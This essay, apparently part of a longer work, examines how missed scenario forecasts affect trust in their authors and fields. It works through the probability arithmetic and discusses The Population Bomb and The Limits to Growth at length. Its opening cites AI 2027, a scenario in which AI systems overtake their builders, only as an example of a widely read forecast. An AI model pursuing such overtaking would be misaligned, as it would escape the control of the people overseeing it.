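# How published long-range scenario forecasts affect the later credibility of a field

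## What a scenario forecast claims, and how a miss should change trust

A scenario forecast is a detailed story, with dates, about how the future could go. People have written them about famine, nuclear war, energy, climate and artificial intelligence, partly because a sequence of events is easier to read and to argue with than a table of probabilities. Only a small professional audience reads most of them, but a few reach newspapers and television and become what outsiders remember of a whole field. This happened with Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) and with *AI 2027* (2025), a story in which AI systems overtake the people who build them.

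A long-range scenario forecast is almost sure to be wrong somewhere, and its authors generally know this when they publish it. Readers can therefore conclude very little from the fact that an event didn't happen on time. They also need to consider what the authors claimed, how firmly they claimed it, and under what conditions.

### Scenarios, forecasts and projections

An airline's analysts might use a forecast, a projection or a scenario to plan next year's budget. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability and a date, such as a 70% chance that earnings will pass $110 million next year. A projection is what a model gives if stated assumptions hold. The analysts might project earnings of $120 million if travel grows by 5%, without claiming that travel will grow that much. A scenario is a detailed, internally consistent story, with or without a stated probability.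 The analysts might write several pages in which fuel gets cheaper in spring, a rival goes bankrupt in June and the airline has taken over its routes by autumn.

Professional sources define "scenario" in conflicting ways. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the United Nations' climate science body, defines a scenario as a plausible picture of a possible future and specifies that "it is not a forecast". *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026), which covers central banks' practice, defines a scenario as a forecast made under alternative assumptions. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a review of the discipline, describe scenarios as narratives about conceivable futures "that are likely to occur". An author using the IPCC definition and a reader using the last one will disagree about whether a scenario that never happened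 was a mistake, and each can cite a respectable source. Under the IPCC glossary, a projection also becomes a forecast once someone brands it "most likely", which a title or headline can do even if the text stays the same.

When a projection misses, the model's error also needs to be separated from the error caused by the world taking a path the analysts had not modelled. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton and Lessler, 2025) gives the example of an airline that projects earnings for 2% and 5% growth in travel and then sees 3%. To use invented figures, suppose the model projected $120 million for 5% growth, and the airline earned $112 million on 3% but would have earned $115 million on 5%. Then $5 million of the $8 million gap comes from the model, and the other $3 million comes from the difference in growth. The two errors can also cancel. If the model projected $112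 million for 2% growth, it would look perfect even if the airline would really have earned $109 million at that rate. Howerton and Lessler argue that the model's own error is the part that matters for judging it, but nobody ever observes the $115 million or the $109 million. A statistician can estimate such figures when there are fifty US states to compare, but a story about the future of a whole civilisation has only one world to draw on, and often no model to rerun.

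Accuracy, calibration and credibility also need to be distinguished. Accuracy is how close a claim came to what happened. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 20% chance, about twenty happen. Credibility is how much an audience believes a source's next claim. A well-calibrated forecaster can be clearly wrong in a widely watched forecast and lose credibility for it. Establishing calibration also takes a long record of forecasts, which a single famous scenario does not provide.

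### What detail does to the odds

Suppose a scenario makes ten independent claims and its author is 80% sure of each. The chance that all ten come true is 0.8^10, or about 11%, and the author should expect about two misses. Two errors would therefore be consistent with the author's stated confidence. Six would be a reason to doubt it, because six or more misses would have less than a 1% chance if each claim really were 80% likely.

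In real storylines, one event leads to the next, which makes the whole story more probable than it would be if the events were independent. If ten claims each had an 80% chance of being true, and either all of them came true or none did, the whole story would also have an 80% chance. But a story can never be more probable than its least probable part, although coherence tends to make it feel that way to readers.

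Cutting the detail also makes a scenario less useful. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk research podcast AXRP, that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people something to test and build on, even when each is unlikely. Lifland also pointed out that a story built only from the most likely steps will be too uneventful. If some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likeliest option will leave it out every month, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. A realistic scenario therefore has to include a few things that its own writers think improbable, and Lifland acknowledged that critics will quote those things back at them.

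### The most likely year and the middle year

Dates bring a separate confusion. The table gives an invented forecaster's probabilities for the year in which some technology arrives.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| 2031 | 8% | 65% |
| Later or never | 35% | |

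The forecast's mode, the single most likely year, is 2027, and its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely, falls in 2030. The two differ because the distribution is skewed, with the most likely individual years coming early but more of the total probability spread over a long tail of later years. The forecaster could therefore truthfully say both "My most likely year is 2027" and "I think it probably won't happen before 2030." *AI 2027* took its date from its lead author's mode, while the team's medians were later, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the launch. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* later objected that newspapers had compared the old mode with new medians.

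The median is better than the mode for scoring a forecast's accuracy. Petropoulos and colleagues note that the median minimises the average size of the error, whereas in general no measure of error is minimised by the mode. An author who puts the modal year on the cover has chosen the date that suits a story, but expects it to be wrong four times in five.

If 2027 passes with no arrival and the forecaster learns nothing else, the forecaster must divide each remaining probability by 0.8 so that the total is again 100%. The chance of arrival is now 46% by the end of 2030 and 56% by the end of 2031. The median has therefore moved from 2030 to 2031, though the forecaster's view of how the technology works has not changed. A journalist who compares the old mode, 2027, with the new median will report a four-year delay.

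### How much one miss should cost

One forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening by some date, and a rival gives it 2%. A reader who cannot tell which of them understands the subject starts with 50% belief in each. The date passes, and the event has not happened.

The forecaster had given that outcome 80% and the rival had given it 98%. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, about 0.82, which measures how probable the outcome was on the forecaster's view relative to the rival's. Multiplying the reader's even odds by this ratio gives 0.82 to 1, so the miss lowers the reader's belief in the forecaster from 50% to about 45%. Had the event happened, the ratio would have been 20 to 2, and that belief would have risen to about 91%.

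The reader gave the event only an 11% chance beforehand, the average of the two views, so a small loss of trust was much more likely than a large gain. Weighted by their chances, the loss and gain balance exactly, which means the reader should have expected no change in trust on average.

Everything changes if the reader took the forecaster to be nearly certain.

| What the reader thinks the forecaster claimed | Belief in the forecaster if the event does not happen | Belief if it does |
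|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 91% |
| 50% | 34% | 96% |
| 90% | 9% | 98% |

The text and the event are the same in every row, but the loss ranges from 5 to 41 points because it depends on the claim readers perceive, whatever the author meant. When the event does happen, sounding certain gains very little (98% against 91% in the right-hand column), because even a modest claim earns most of the available credit against a rival that gave the event a 2% chance. The Brier score, a standard measure that squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, similarly penalizes overstatement. After a non-event, the penalty is 0.04 for someone who said 20% and 0.81 for someone who said 90%.

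Many institutions decline to give probabilities for their scenarios. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) quotes the UK's National Grid: "We do not apply probabilities to any of our scenarios." They have respectable reasons, since the elements of a scenario depend on one another in ways that are hard to calculate, and the decisions it is supposed to inform will alter its chances. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* still counts the missing probabilities as a limitation, because without them nobody can tell how well a set of scenarios covers the actual risks. Omitting them also hurts credibility. If the credibility lost after a miss depends on what the audience thought the forecast claimed, an author who gives no probability leaves the audience to guess one, and a vivid story with a year on it sounds more likely than 20%. Supplying a probability only after the miss will not help much, because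 a hostile reader has no reason to believe it.

Small losses of trust also add up. If the forecaster makes five separate claims of this kind, each at 20% against the rival's 2%, and all five fail, the reader's belief in the forecaster should fall to about 27%. After ten failures it should be about 12%. The effect is similar if the whole invented timetable passes without an arrival. The forecaster gave arrival by the end of 2030 a 57% chance, and a rival at 2% a year gave it 8%, so if nothing has arrived by then, belief in the forecaster should be about 32%. Missing the modal year should therefore barely reduce trust, but going well past the median is substantial evidence against the forecaster, though still far from a refutation.

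The arithmetic includes only two views of the world and treats trust as a judgement about who is right, although people also ask whether a source is honest. It gives a standard for how much a miss should matter but does not describe how readers behave.

### Warnings that prevent what they warn of

So far we have assumed that a forecast does not affect the event it predicts, but many scenario authors hope theirs will. A self-defeating forecast is a warning that fails to come true because people acted on it.

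In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) work through a simplified Covid-19 case in which officials impose social distancing whenever the published chance of a wave of infections exceeds one half, and distancing always stops the wave. Any number the forecaster publishes will be wrong. If it is 90%, officials act and no wave comes, but if it is 10%, they do nothing and the wave comes.

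The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought in 1928 that this sort of feedback made economic forecasting impossible. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, that if the public's response varies smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will still be correct after it is published. Suppose the chance of a wave is 90% if nobody issues a warning, and falls by half a point for every point of published probability. Publishing 90% then lowers the real chance to 45%, while publishing 60% lowers it to 60%, matching the forecast. The Covid example has no such forecast because the officials' response jumps at one half. The self-consistent 60% understates the danger of doing nothing, so a forecaster who cares only about being right in public would publish a weaker warning.

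Boeken and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem with conditional forecasts, such as predicting a wave if officials do nothing and no wave if they impose distancing. Both predictions can be right whatever the officials choose, provided the forecast affects infections only through that choice. But they also prove that the usual scoring rules, which normally reward honest probabilities, can fail to do so once the forecast influences the outcome. One reason is that a forecaster can also improve a score by steering people towards the outcome that is easier to predict.

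A miss should reduce trust much less when the forecast assumed that nobody would act and people then did. Suppose the forecaster in the central example had said 90% if nobody acts and 10% if they do, against a rival's 2% either way. If people act and nothing happens, belief in the forecaster should fall from 50% to about 48%. A reader who never heard of the condition, or doesn't believe that anyone acted, will lower it to 9%. Anyone whose prediction failed can claim that a response prevented the outcome, so the claim needs evidence that the response took place, came early enough and was big enough to matter. A condition that the author wrote down beforehand deserves much more weight than one remembered afterwards.

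### Whose trust is at stake

People who complain that a failed forecast "damaged credibility" may mean the credibility of the author, the field or a policy cause, and each can change without the others. An author can become known for being wrong while the field is unaffected. A cause such as family planning or emissions limits can lose support even though specialists think no worse of its science, or keep its support because that support never depended on the forecast.

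The most direct evidence of an author's credibility is how people receive the next claim, including whether officials still cite the author, whether journalists still call, and whether a later warning gets the response an earlier one got. Petropoulos and colleagues report that people's acceptance of a source's forecasts depends more on credibility built through experience with the source than on credibility presumed from its standing, and that repeated inaccuracy can lead people to revise how credible they find it. Continued fame is poor evidence either way, since people may keep quoting an author as a cautionary example.

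Surveys are the obvious way to measure trust in a field, but they need to distinguish between the reasons people trust or distrust it. *An anchor in troubled times*, a study of trust in science before and during the pandemic, separates trust in scientists' expertise from trust in their integrity and good intentions. Its expertise-related reasons for distrust included "Scientists often make mistakes". A missed forecast should mostly reduce trust in expertise, while a suspicion that forecasters exaggerated on purpose would reduce trust in their integrity, which is probably harder to repair. In November 2020, after months of public argument over the pandemic, 71% of respondents agreed that expertise was a reason to trust scientists, up from 67% in September 2019. This shows that trust in scientists in general can hold up through a period full of contested predictions, but not that missed forecasts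 are harmless. A survey about "scientists" may also be too broad to detect damage to one small field.

Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, studied how the withdrawal of a paper affects related work. The study covered more than 1,000 retractions in the life sciences, according to MIT News. Compared with carefully chosen controls, related articles had a lasting 5 to 10% fall in their citation rate, and the affected fields drew fewer new papers and less funding. The effects were worse after fraud or misconduct than after honest mistakes. In the working-paper version, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2012) found the pattern consistent with scientists avoiding a tainted field to protect their own reputations, but could not rule out that the scientists had learned its foundations were weak. So one group's failure can harm others who had no part in it. It is uncertain how far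 this applies to scenarios, because a retraction is a formal finding that a paper should not stand, and the audience in that study was other scientists, who can check the work for themselves.

For a policy cause, evidence of lost support comes from polls about the measure itself, from votes and budgets, and from whether opponents cite the failed forecast when they argue against it. This loss is the hardest to attribute to a forecast, because bills fail and budgets shrink for many reasons, and people may quote the forecast in a hearing after the decision has already been made. Azoulay and colleagues could compare affected papers with similar unaffected ones, but there is no matching field in which a famous scenario was never published. The case for lost support therefore has to rest on timing and on the reasons decision-makers gave.

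## The Population Bomb (1968): dated famine predictions that failed

At the start of 1968, Paul Ehrlich was a Stanford entomologist known to other biologists for his butterfly research but to few other people. That May, Ballantine and the Sierra Club, a conservation group, published *The Population Bomb*, a 95-cent paperback that Ehrlich had written quickly with his wife Anne, though only his name appeared on the cover. Readers ignored it at first, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, but it eventually sold millions of copies and made him a celebrity.

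### Forecasts and scenarios in one book

Ehrlich (1968) declared on the first page of *The Population Bomb* that the "battle to feed all of humanity is over". He predicted that hundreds of millions would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. He gave no probability, but his wording implied near certainty. In the first chapter he admitted that the scale of the famines was hard to guess, but he still wrote that "there will be famines".

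Ehrlich called the three scenarios in the second chapter "just possibilities, not predictions" and said none would come true as written. In one, a war in Thailand ends with Chinese nuclear devices exploding off the West Coast and more than 100 million Americans dead. In another, famine and revolution lead to a general nuclear war in 1980, and cockroaches are the most intelligent creatures to survive. In the "cheerful" scenario, the United States cuts off food to India and Egypt, a pope approves of abortion, and perhaps half a billion people starve to death. Ehrlich challenged readers to write a more optimistic one.

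The Population Bomb describes its three scenarios as possibilities, not predictions, so critics are unfair to count the nuclear wars in them as failed predictions. The famines do count, because Ehrlich had already forecast mass hunger as a fact. That is why it occurs in all three scenarios, even the most optimistic.

*The Population Bomb* sold slowly at first, but Ballantine had printed it four times by January 1969 and reprinted it every month from that September. By 1971 it had sold more than 2 million copies, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*. Johnny Carson interviewed Ehrlich for an hour on *The Tonight Show* and had him back more than twenty times. Few of Carson's viewers probably knew about the disclaimer in the book's second chapter. While promoting the book in Britain, Ehrlich said it was likely that England would not exist in the year 2000, according to the Washington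 Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb*. *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026), a mostly sympathetic appraisal by an environmental historian, repeats the prediction but omits the word "likely".

### What happened instead

Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, famines killed fewer than 9 million people between 1970 and 2022, compared with about 130 million in the century before. Even if "hundreds of millions" meant only 200 million, Ehrlich's figure for one decade was more than twenty times the number who died in famines over that whole period.

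The foundation counts only episodes that killed at least 100,000 people, and Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025) notes that the list's compilers think of it as a catalogue for drawing general conclusions. The list also leaves out chronic hunger, which, by an estimate Ehrlich used, would kill 3.5 million people in 1968 alone. Including those deaths could bring the total to tens of millions per decade, but Ehrlich called the 3.5 million "a mere handful" next to what was coming, and an increase on that scale would be visible in the world death rate. In a world of about four billion people, 200 million extra deaths over ten years would have added about 5 deaths per 1,000 people each year to the 1968 rate of 12. The rate had fallen to 8 by 2023, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, a hostile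 obituary in a libertarian magazine. It also reports that daily calories per person have risen by more than a third since the 1960s. A 2010 United Nations report, cited in Wikipedia's article on *The Population Bomb*, still counted 925 million people in constant hunger, though the undernourished share of the world's population had halved since the book came out.

Ehrlich mainly failed to foresee how much crop yields would rise. In the Green Revolution, governments and research institutes brought high-yield wheat and rice, pesticides and farm machinery to poorer countries. Ehrlich knew about the new varieties and called them hopeful, but thought it too early to judge their potential. He also wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who expected India to feed itself by 1971, "if ever". Norman Borlaug, who won the 1970 Nobel Peace Prize for leading the crop programme,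 shared his concern about population growth. Kovarik recounts that Borlaug said in his Nobel lecture that the programme had provided only a temporary reprieve and that population control was still essential.

Ehrlich also underestimated how far birth rates would fall. He argued that voluntary family planning could not control population because couples in poor countries wanted large families. Fertility is now below 2.1 births per woman, the level that keeps a population steady, in over half of all countries. It fell too slowly to explain why the predicted famines did not happen in the 1970s, but its decline helps explain why they did not happen in later decades.

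The Population Bomb does not appear to have been a self-defeating forecast, one that prevents the disaster it predicts. Ehrlich predicted famine whatever governments did, not only if they failed to act. He wrote that even drastic population control, the remedy he cared about most, "need[s] decades to work", so it could not have saved anyone in the 1970s. He allowed that crash programmes to grow more food might save many lives, but only as "a stay of execution". He also backed a proposal to sort hungry countries as army medics sort the wounded and to send no more food to the hopeless ones, which probably included India. Growing more food worked, but it was not the response he urged, and plant breeders had produced the new varieties before the book appeared, which suggests that his warning did not prompt it.

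### The bet with Julian Simon

Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, believed that when a material becomes scarce, its price rises, people look for new supplies and substitutes, and the material ends up cheaper than before. He offered to bet that any raw material would be cheaper on any future date the other side named. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted. They chose a ten-year term and a notional $1,000 worth of five metals: copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals cost more than $1,000 in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would.

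The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but the metals got cheaper. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Reason gives the fall in price as more than 50%, while HumanProgress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon-Ehrlich Bet* gives it as 36%. The difference is about the size we would expect if the larger figure compares the cheque with the original $1,000 and the smaller one with $1,000 plus ten years of inflation, or roughly $1,590.

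The Daily Omnivore's *Simon–Ehrlich Wager* (2013) quotes Ehrlich's reply, "The bet doesn't mean anything." He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says that all is well as he passes the tenth floor.

Later analyses partly support Ehrlich. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, replayed the bet with the same metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of the time. He would have won 61% of the ten-year periods, with an average gain of 10.5%, according to HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?*, which takes Simon's side. The result depends heavily on the starting year. In a tally from Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010), Simon wins from eight of the ten starting years in the 1980s, four of the ten in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, although the last group had not yet run for a full decade.

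The researcher Hannah Ritchie found that the prices hardly changed over the whole century, Marketplace (2025) reported. This is compatible with Ehrlich's average gain because a percentage rise is larger than the percentage fall that reverses it. A price that doubles in one decade and halves in the next ends where it started, but its average change per decade is +25%.

Metal prices are also a doubtful measure of what the two men were arguing about. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects that prices reflect how scarce one resource is relative to others, not how much of all resources is left. Ehrlich would have preferred to bet on some measure of the environment.

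The result should therefore change a reader's belief in Simon's theory only a little. Suppose his theory gave a 60% chance that these metals would get cheaper over ten years, and Ehrlich's gave 39%, which is about how often they got cheaper in the historical replay. Simon's win should then raise belief in his theory from 50% to about 61%. The result does show that Ehrlich was wrong about five metals he had picked himself, over a term he had agreed to. Because he had chosen the metals, his later dismissal of their price as "a minor point" was unconvincing.

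People who lose a bet seldom change their minds. Meadows, an environmental scientist who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, compared Paul Ehrlich's loss to Julian Simon with a $100 bet that the climate scientist James Hansen won a few months later, after 1990 proved to be the hottest year on record. The loser, a sceptic named Ellsaesser, said that Hansen had "lucked out" and kept the same opinion.

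The famines Ehrlich predicted did not happen, which was much stronger evidence against him than his lost bet with Julian Simon on the prices of tin and other metals. Yet most of his obituaries mention the cheque he sent Simon, perhaps because a payment to an opponent is easy to understand.

### Population policy and sterilisation in India

Ehrlich became the first president of Zero Population Growth, an American campaign group now called Population Connection. In 1972 the first United Nations conference on the environment ranked population growth with pollution and underdevelopment among the most urgent problems. *The Population Bomb* surely helped to spread this concern, but two American bestsellers had given similar warnings in 1948. The book took its title from a pamphlet that the Hugh Moore Fund, a private foundation, had been distributing since 1954, in more than two million copies.

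The most serious charge against the book is that it led to forced sterilisation. After India's government suspended civil liberties in the 1970s, its officials sterilised an estimated 6 million men in a single year. The Washington Examiner traces that campaign to a passage in which Ehrlich discussed a plan to sterilise every Indian father of three or more children. He wrote that America should have pressed India to go ahead and should have sent helicopters, vehicles and doctors, which he called "coercion in a good cause".

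The passage proves that Ehrlich wanted compulsory sterilisation, but it is poor evidence that he caused it. The plan he endorsed came from an Indian official, Sripati Chandrasekhar, who had proposed it before the book came out, and India had run an official birth control programme since 1951. Danny Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the Ehrlichs' work "encouraged" India's sterilisations and China's one-child policy, and also credits it with helping women around the world to get contraception and abortion. Some encouragement is plausible, since Ehrlich told a huge audience that compulsion was reasonable. But to show that it changed what happened in India, one would want evidence that Indian officials cited the book or that American officials tied aid to sterilisation because of it, and neither Dorling nor the Examiner gives any.

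In the last chapter, "What if I'm wrong?", Ehrlich argued that acting on his warning was a safe bet because, even if he was mistaken, people would be "better fed, better housed, and happier". This argument leaves out the harm that the measures themselves would do to people sterilised by force or families whose food aid stopped, whether or not a famine was coming.

### How critics used the misses in 2026

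Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, and within days his famine forecast was back in the news. Reason quoted it at the top of its obituary, then turned to current controversies, treating his 2017 warning of "biological annihilation" as another false alarm alongside three extinction forecasts other scientists made in the 1970s. Moss (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*, contrasted the book with today's very low birth rates in countries such as South Korea and Japan.

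Some of this distrust is reasonable, because someone who was nearly certain and badly wrong should be believed less the next time. But other biologists have also counted species, and Ehrlich's failed famine predictions are very weak evidence about whether they counted correctly.

Ehrlich's attitude to his errors angered critics at least as much as the errors did. The Washington Examiner wrote that being wrong is no crime, but that Ehrlich "proved utterly incapable of admitting his mistakes". Its strongest evidence was his answer to people who complained when the television programme *60 Minutes* interviewed him about extinction in 2022: "If I'm always wrong so is science". He said that all his work, including *The Population Bomb*, had been peer reviewed. This reply was especially bad for the field because it invited people who distrusted Ehrlich to distrust other scientists too.

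Forty years after the book, he had conceded in Publishers Weekly's *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich* that the Green Revolution was more successful than they had expected. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) admitted that the scenarios were "way off, especially in their timing". But he had never presented the scenarios as predictions, so this concession did not address the main error, the unqualified forecast in the prologue. That same year he called the book "way too optimistic".

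Ehrlich's defenders have conceded more than he did. Nater (2026), in *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death*, written for Population Connection, accepts that the death toll was far below the forecast and that the book's openness to coercion deserves criticism. Nater argues that the Green Revolution fed people in ways that harmed the environment, through deforestation, water shortage and climate change, and that Ehrlich was right to warn about such damage. That may be a good argument about the environment, but it is a different claim from Ehrlich's forecast of famine in the 1970s.

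Nater also complains that the press treated the absence of the predicted famines as proof that the planet has no limits. *Reason* comes close to that, but the *Washington Post* editorial that Nater quotes accuses Ehrlich of distracting people from real problems, which it says include climate change and pollution. A critic can evidently hold the failed predictions against Ehrlich without holding them against environmental science.

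Ehrlich kept his standing among scientists. *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026), from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, records that he won both a MacArthur Fellowship and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' Crafoord Prize in 1990, the same year he paid Julian Simon for losing their bet. The Crafoord was for research on fragmented animal and plant populations, a subject separate from the famine forecast. Journalists also kept calling him, and Johnny Carson had him on again in January 1980, after the decade of predicted famines had ended.

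None of the 2026 obituaries and rebuttals cites a survey on whether the public came to trust environmental scientists less. Nater infers the public's view of Ehrlich from press coverage, which mostly reflects what editors and columnists think. Better evidence would come from polls on trust in environmental scientists from before and after the 1970s, or from an experiment in which only some participants are told about the failed forecast before all of them rate their trust in a current warning.

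## The Limits to Growth (1972): conditional scenarios remembered as predictions

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, is a short book about a computer model of the world. Its best-known graph shows industry and population collapsing in the twenty-first century. Almost all of its statements about the future are conditional, unlike Ehrlich's predictions of famine, but the book also gained a reputation for failed prophecy.

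The project began in June 1970, when Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal group of industrialists, scientists and officials worried about global problems. Forrester had already modelled factories and cities, and he sketched a model of the world on the flight home (MacNeil, 2025, *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*). A team under his former student Dennis Meadows developed the sketch into a larger model, World3.

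### How World3 produces a collapse

World3 calculates how population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, nonrenewable resources and pollution change from 1900 to 2100. Each is a single worldwide figure, so all minerals and fuels form one stock.

Growth comes from two feedback loops. More people have more babies, and more machines produce more goods, including new machines. Population and capital both keep growing as long as births exceed deaths and investment exceeds wear.

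Other links tie the five quantities together. Industry supplies the tractors and fertiliser that raise harvests, and better food and health care lower the death rate. People want fewer children as they get richer, but only after a delay of perhaps a generation or two. Factories and farms pollute, and heavy pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests. Industry also uses up resources, and as the best deposits run out, extracting each ton takes more capital.

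The "standard run" in The Limits to Growth assumed no great change in how the world had worked for the past century, and enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. In this run, industry collapses because extracting resources takes up a growing share of its machines. As an invented example, suppose that 5 of every 100 machines wear out each year, and that every ten machines not needed for mining can build one new machine a year. When mining uses 5 of the 100, the other 95 build 9.5, and the stock grows by 4.5. When mining uses 50, the rest build 5, just enough to replace the worn-out ones. When mining uses 70, the rest build only 3, and the stock shrinks by 2.

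Farms and hospitals depend on industry, so food and medical care then decline as well. Population keeps rising for a while because people born in the boom years have not yet had children. It falls once hunger and poor health care push up the death rate. This delay is one reason the run overshoots instead of levelling off.

Meadows and colleagues then tested changes that might prevent the collapse. When they doubled the resources, industry grew larger and pollution caused the collapse. Pollution still caused it when they also assumed that recycling would cut the need for new materials by three-quarters from 1975. Cleaner industry, better harvests and perfect birth control postponed the end of growth, but it still came before 2100. The model avoided collapse only when the simulated society deliberately stopped the growth of both population and capital.

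Some of the links in the model had very little evidence behind them. *The Limits to Growth* admitted that the effect of pollution on lifespan was "almost totally unknown" and used a guessed curve, in which ten times the pollution does almost no harm and a hundred times does a great deal. It defended the guess on the grounds that other plausible curves gave the same general pattern of growth and collapse.

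### What the authors claimed

The book's first conclusion is that if present trends "continue unchanged", growth will reach its limits within a hundred years, and the "most probable result" will be a sudden and uncontrollable fall in population and industry. The second is that people can change those trends and reach a stable state in which everyone's basic needs are met. The standard run is therefore a projection, and the first conclusion is a conditional forecast whose period ends in 2072.

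Meadows and colleagues wrote that their graphs were "not exact predictions" for any particular year. They deliberately left off the vertical scales and made the time axis vague. They compared themselves to someone who throws a ball into the air and knows it will come down, but not how high it will go or where it will land.

*The Limits to Growth* is less careful elsewhere. After describing the standard run, it says that without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century". The sentence still includes the condition, but a hurried reader will remember the word "certainly".

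The condition is also hard to apply. Technology had already been advancing rapidly for a century, so it is unclear whether further progress would count as a change. If better technology keeps growth going beyond 2072, defenders could say the condition was not met, and critics could say the model was wrong about technology.

### How long the minerals would last

The part of the book most open to misquotation was a table of nineteen minerals and fuels, separate from World3. For each one, the authors calculated how long known reserves would last. Known chromium reserves were about 775 million tons, and the world mined 1.85 million tons a year, so the reserves would last 420 years at that rate.

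Chromium reserves would have lasted 420 years at constant use, but use was growing by 2.6% a year. If use grows at a rate *r*, reserves that would last *s* years at constant use will last ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* years. For chromium this is ln(0.026 × 420 + 1)/0.026, or about 95 years, by which time yearly use would be about twelve times its starting level. Five times the reserves would last only 154 years, because each extra decade would use up so much.

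| Resource | Years at constant use | Years at growing use | Growing use, five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Tin | 17 | 15 | 61 |
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |

The middle column of the table assumes that nobody finds any more of a resource and that its use keeps growing at the same rate whatever happens to the price. A reader who adds those figures to 1972 will conclude that the book predicted gold would run out in 1981 and oil in 1992. Those predictions would be plainly wrong. Meadows and colleagues wrote that real availability depended on much more, including ore grades, mining technology and substitutes. When they put such factors into a separate model, chromium lasted 125 years. They did forecast that most important minerals would be "extremely costly" in a hundred years if demand kept growing. All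 five metals in Ehrlich's bet with Julian Simon appear in the table, but the bet was settled in 1990, far too early to test a forecast for the 2070s.

The Limits to Growth is partly to blame for the confusion. It introduced the figure for growing use as "the probable lifetime of each resource", assuming that consumption kept growing, and said that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at that rate.

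The mix-up began within weeks of publication. In their New York Times review of the book, Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972) described a run of World3 in which silver, tungsten and mercury are "exhausted within 40 years". World3 could not have produced this result, because it has only one pooled resource. The reviewers had probably combined the model with the book's resource table, whose constant-use column gives silver 16 years, tungsten 40 and mercury 13. They also dated the fall in income per person to about 2020, reading a year off an axis that the authors had deliberately blurred.

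### The launch and the critics

*The Limits to Growth* sold around 12 million copies in more than thirty languages, according to *Towards The Limits to Growth?* (Seefried 2011), a historian's study of the book's reception in West Germany and Britain. By the autumn of 1973 the book had been the topic of at least twenty television programmes and fifty conferences. Its marketing also attracted attention, and in March 1972 *Science* headlined its article "Hard Sell for a Computer View of Doomsday".

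Seefried attributes the book's success partly to the authority of computers and partly to an already spreading discontent with economic growth. The 1973 oil crisis then seemed to prove the book right, although an embargo and a price rise imposed by exporters are poor evidence that the world is running out of oil.

Passell and colleagues called the book "empty and misleading" and summed it up as "Garbage In, Garbage Out". Their best argument was about technology. In World3, demand grows by a percentage every year, while technology improves by a fixed amount and then stops. Doubling the resources and cutting the need for new materials by three-quarters makes the stock go eight times as far, but if use grows by 4% a year, the stock lasts at most 52 years longer. If technology also improved by 4% a year, it could offset the growth for as long as the improvement lasted. The outcome depends on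 whether technical progress can continue at a steady percentage, and the reviewers thought the best estimates showed that it was. They also objected that the model left out the response to rising prices, which was the basis of Simon's later bet with Ehrlich.

The economist William Nordhaus's "Measurement Without Data" (1973) is often cited as a refutation of *The Limits to Growth*, but it is a fierce attack on World2, Forrester's earlier and simpler model. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the book, recounts the exchange in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018). Nordhaus complained that none of Forrester's equations came from "actual data or empirical studies". When he plotted one of them, which linked birth rates to living standards, against figures from real countries, the two disagreed badly. Forrester replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had held food, crowding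 and pollution constant, although in reality these change with income. When Forrester ran the whole model, birth rates fell as income rose, roughly as in the data. This answers Nordhaus's test, but getting the direction of one trend right is weak support for a model that runs to 2100.

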